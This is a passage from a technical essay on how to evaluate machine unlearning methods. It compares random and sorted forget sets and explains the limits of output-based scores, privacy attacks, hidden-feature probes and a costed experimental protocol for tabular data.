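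The original network, however, labels almost all of its training photographs correctly. It gets roughly one in twenty of the removed photographs right only because it trained on them, and that is something to remove. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a measure of this called the memorisation score. For an example $i$ with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

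$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $f$ is the trained model and the probabilities are over training seeds. If the score is near 0, the original model already treats the example as a retrained model would. Zhao and colleagues compared three forget sets of 3,000 photographs, with the lowest, middling and highest scores. For the lowest, doing nothing was among the best options. For the highest, it was very poor. Most training examples have low scores, so a random forget set consists mainly of examples for which doing nothing works well.

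This dilution can make an almost idle method look good. Zhao and colleagues rate methods by how closely they match retraining on the forget set, the retained data and the test set:

$$(1-|\Delta_{\text{forget}}|)(1-|\Delta_{\text{retained}}|)(1-|\Delta_{\text{test}}|),$$

where each $\Delta$ is a difference in accuracy. Fan and colleagues tested a method called CF-k, which trains only the last few layers further on the retained data. After a random removal, its network still labelled 99.98% of the forget set correctly, compared with 94.72% for retraining, so it had forgotten next to nothing. Applying the formula to their averages gives CF-k 0.95, slightly more than the 0.94 for fine-tuning the whole network, which matched retraining much better on the forget set.

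Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model can retain a lot of information about data chosen for removal, even when its accuracy doesn't reveal this. They trained small linear classifiers on features of CIFAR-10 photographs, deliberately letting them overfit, and chose a random 10% of each classifier's training data to remove. An attacker then tried to tell these photographs from ones the classifier had never used. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a photograph chosen for removal above an unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack scored 0.81 against the unchanged classifiers and 0.50 against retrained ones, although validation accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.5% for both.

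Traces in an ordinary network were fainter. For 5,000 random photographs, an attack that only compared the losses of removed and unused photographs scored 0.55 against the unchanged network. A finer test, which compared each photograph's result with its usual result under retraining, scored 0.69 at distinguishing the unchanged network from a retrained one.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that averages over random examples understate the privacy risk, because some examples are much easier to detect than others. Their attack targets vulnerable examples. After a method based on gradient ascent was used to remove CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the attack detected at least 20% of the removed images while falsely flagging only 1% of unused ones. Seo and colleagues' argument therefore holds for accuracy when the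 data are redundant, but not for privacy.

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *When unlearning is free* (2025). They estimate each training point's influence on the model and leave low-influence points out of the removal. Doing this for both the forget set and the retained data cut running time by up to about 50%, with similar accuracy and privacy.

Their estimate adds up the influence of individual points, which makes it risky for long sorted sequences. In the earlier ten-group example, every point has zero influence on its own. An owner who skipped each request for that reason would still be using a whole group's data after everyone in it had asked to leave. At that stage, a retrained model would lose 5 points of accuracy, while the owner's model would lose none. Kleiman and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate grows at most with the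 square of the share of data removed, but only for small forget sets and well-behaved losses. Removing 10% of the data instead of 1% multiplies that bound by 100.

Removing random cases can still expose methods that damage the model. A retrained model is about as accurate on a random forget set as on new cases. If a method pushes forget-set accuracy well below test accuracy, it has produced a different model from the one retraining would give, and it will probably harm similar test cases too. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 networks, most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it.

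### What output scores cannot prove

Accuracy and many privacy attacks use only a model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on outputs can establish that a network has lost the removed information. One can attach the original network's hidden features to the last layer of any updated network, with the new connections set to zero. The outputs stay the same on every input, so every output score does too, but anyone who can look inside the network can read the old features.

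Simple edits have nearly the same effect in practice. Seo and colleagues continued training only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs from the retained classes. Accuracy on the removed class fell from 92.9% to 0%, the same as with retraining, and a standard privacy attack found no trace of the class. But a new linear classifier trained on the network's hidden features still recognised the class 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a retrained network.

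Information with no effect on a network's outputs may be harmless if outsiders can only see predictions, but not if the owner shares the network or trains it further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a small mark on an image that makes a poisoned network output the attacker's label. After they edited the last layer, the mark still worked on 40% of images. One more training step on a batch that included eight poisoned images raised this to 97%. A network never trained on poisoned data stayed at 1% after the same step.

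In a test of hidden features, the target should be the range of results from several retrained networks, because features learned from other classes also help to recognise the removed one. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the cat class from CIFAR-10, a new last layer recognised between 65% and 67% of cats in retrained networks. With SalUn, which trains the most affected parameters on random labels, it recognised 88%, so too much information about cats remained. With their own edit, it recognised none, which also fails to match retraining.

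### Average orders and worst orders

Researchers disagree about which removals to test. Random removal is simple, and anyone can repeat it on another dataset without deciding which points are important. Each draw is independent, so the average over draws has a clear meaning. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), who compare 23 methods in *MUBox*, object that random draws introduce bias because some are unusually easy or hard. This is variance rather than bias, and more draws reduce it. Their stronger objection is that earlier work mostly tested random and class-wise removal, which they call the simplest scenarios, and that even leading methods performed inconsistently across the six scenarios they tested.

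Sorted and adversarial removals can expose failures that a random draw would almost never produce. They may also resemble real events, such as an authors' guild withdrawing all its members' books. But an adversarial sequence may be one that no group of people would request, and an experimenter can tune it against one method, even unintentionally.

Fan and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading the term "worst case" can be. They searched for the forget set that is hardest to erase, with a program that repeatedly simulated one removal method and then picked the points the simulated model still predicted best. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials for random forget sets and for the sets the search found, each with 10% of CIFAR-10:

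| Method | Random set (%) | Hardest to erase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.38 | 94.66 |
| CF-k | 94.45 | 94.34 |
| SalUn | 93.95 | 94.03 |
| Boundary expanding | 91.79 | 75.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.02 | 91.58 |
| SCRUB | 83.15 | 92.78 |

A network retrained without the "worst-case" photographs did slightly better than one retrained without random ones. The search had picked typical examples that the remaining data cover well, and the retrained network labelled all of them correctly. These photographs are hard to erase in the sense that a model predicts them well whether or not it has seen them, so a method that does nothing gets almost the same results on them as retraining does. CF-k's average difference from retraining, over four measures of accuracy and forgetting, fell from 4.36 points on the random sets to 0.08 on these.

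The ranking also changed. Boundary expanding, which gives the removed photographs new labels, lost 16 points, while SCRUB gained almost 10. SCRUB's standard deviation on the random sets was 17.9 points, so one or two failed runs could explain its low average there. Neither column is a stricter test than the other, and an experimenter who used only one would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one method.

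Li and colleagues similarly define their "worst-case" scenario as removing the examples with the lowest loss. To test accuracy, an experimenter needs removals that make a retrained model less accurate, or that make the updated model differ more from the retrained one. Removing data class by class or most valuable first are better candidates, though neither order was always severe in the earlier tabular results.

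Evidence on who asks for erasure would help settle which removal orders matter, but Dam and colleagues found none in 2023. An owner with a log of past requests could replay it or use it to estimate which groups leave more often. Without such evidence, the experimenter should report random and sorted orders separately. Averaging five random sequences with three sorted ones would imply, without evidence, that three in eight real sequences are sorted.

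### A protocol for tabular data

The following design covers removal sequences chosen in advance. Adaptive requests need a separate test, in which each method gets its own sequence and retraining baseline.

1. Write down the methods, the largest acceptable loss, the confidence level and the measures of removal before running anything.
2. Make ten random splits of the data into training, validation and test records. Keep each person's records together, and never delete anything from the test set.
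3. Train the standard learner on each split with a new training seed. Do the same for any modified learner that a method needs.
4. Draw five random removal sequences for each split. Add three sorted ones: class by class, most valuable first and oldest first. Estimate the values from validation records, and draw a new class order for each split. If the records have no dates, replace the oldest-first sequence with one in which a chosen group is more likely to leave.
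5. Give every method the same tuning budget, using sequences that play no part in the final results.
6. Run every method through the same eight sequences in the same batch sizes. Save the updated model after removing 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training records.
7. Retrain each learner from scratch at the same five checkpoints.
8. Measure the test accuracy of the updated, retrained and unchanged models, overall and for each class. Measure removal as well.
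9. Run approximate methods on the same forget set in several different orders.
10. Report the paired accuracy gap for each order and checkpoint, together with the retrained model's accuracy, the upfront loss and the computing time.

The checkpoints have to suit the data. If the smaller of two classes holds 25% of the records and is removed first, none of its records remain at the 30% checkpoint, and every learner can only predict the other class. Removing data class by class then requires earlier checkpoints.

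Tuning deserves as much care as the removal sequences. Li and colleagues ran each method with the settings from its original paper, which may have suited the new tests better for some methods than for others. Settings can change accuracy greatly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the penalty on large parameters without considering the noise that certified removal needs, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Accuracy was 94.76% when they accounted for the noise when choosing the penalty.

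The tuning rule should reward closeness to a retrained model in both accuracy and removal, and experimenters must fix it in advance. If they pick the learning rate that best preserves accuracy, it may be so small that the model hardly changes. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove ten random photographs, and some runs appeared to succeed without damaging the model. But those runs required the right learning rate and stopping point, which an owner without retrained models for comparison would not know.

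Measuring removal well can take more retraining than measuring accuracy. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compare the predictions of 100 updated models with those of 100 retrained ones for each forget set. An experimenter could do this for one random and one sorted forget set, and for the rest compare only the updated model's forget-set accuracy with that of a retrained model. For neural networks, the detailed test should include hidden features.

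### Separating the order from the points

For step 9, the experimenter can take the oldest 20% of the records and remove them in shuffled orders as well as oldest first. The retraining baselines already exist. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

| Records removed | Processing order | Retrained (%) | Updated (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | Random | 84.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
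| Oldest 20% | Shuffled | 82.5 | 81.9 | 0.6 |
| Oldest 20% | Oldest first | 82.5 | 81.0 | 1.5 |

Oldest-first removal leaves the updated model 3.2 points less accurate than random removal does. The set effect accounts for 2.0 of those points and the path effect for 0.9. The other 0.3 points arise because the method handles the oldest records less well in any order.

Testing ten shuffled removal orders, and repeating one of them with ten unlearning seeds, would show whether the 0.9-point difference is more than chance. Exact methods need only a quick check for programming errors.

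The permutation test should measure how well the data was removed as well as the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues split a forget set of photographs into three parts, according to whether the model had memorised them slightly, moderately or strongly, and removed the parts one after another. Scores on their combined accuracy measure were similar whether they removed the least or the most memorised part first, but the results of a privacy attack could differ.

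### What it costs and what to cut first

With ten trained models, eight sequences and five checkpoints, the protocol needs

$$10 \times (5+3) \times 5 = 400$$

retrained models per learner, besides the ten original ones. All methods that start from the standard learner share the same 400. A method with its own learner, such as one that adds noise during training, needs another 400. Each method also has to process 80 sequences.

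Retraining 400 times takes less than seven hours for a tabular model that trains in one minute, but would take four and a half days for the image networks in Lanyon and colleagues' experiment. The 400 results are not independent, so the experimenter should first average the five random sequences within each split, then calculate the confidence interval from the ten splits, with the correction for overlapping training data.

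The first saving costs almost nothing. An exact method's updated models can serve as their own baselines, so its modified learner needs only a few retrained models, to check that the program works. After that, the experimenter can shrink the design in this order:

| Design | Trained models | Random sequences | Sorted sequences | Checkpoints | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 400 |
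| Fewer checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 240 |
| Fewer random sequences too | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 150 |
| Fewer trained models too | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 90 |

The number of checkpoints is the first thing to cut because neighbouring ones usually give similar results. Three checkpoints, including the last one, can still show whether the accuracy loss is growing, though they may miss a temporary drop.

It is better to cut random sequences before trained models, because each split has its own sequences and two per split still give 20 in total. With the invented variances from the earlier example of crossed runs, going from five sequences per split to two raises the standard deviation of the mean from 0.51 to 0.59 points. Keeping five sequences per split but only four trained models also gives 20 sequences, but raises the standard deviation to 0.81 points.

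Another option is to use a single split and train the ten models with different seeds. If the sorted sequences don't depend on the trained model, this leaves only 40 different sets of retained data, and retraining three times on each takes 120 models instead of 400. This is reasonable for a first look, but the results apply to only one split, so they are a poor basis for a general claim.

Even the smallest design should keep the sorted sequences, the unchanged model and the pairing with retraining. The unchanged model needs no extra training. Where even 90 retrainings are impractical, as with large language models, the experimenter can study data added during fine-tuning, so that the baseline only needs to repeat that last stage. Otherwise, a few forget sets with several retrained models each are better than many forget sets with none. Any claim about accuracy should name the sets and orders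 tested.
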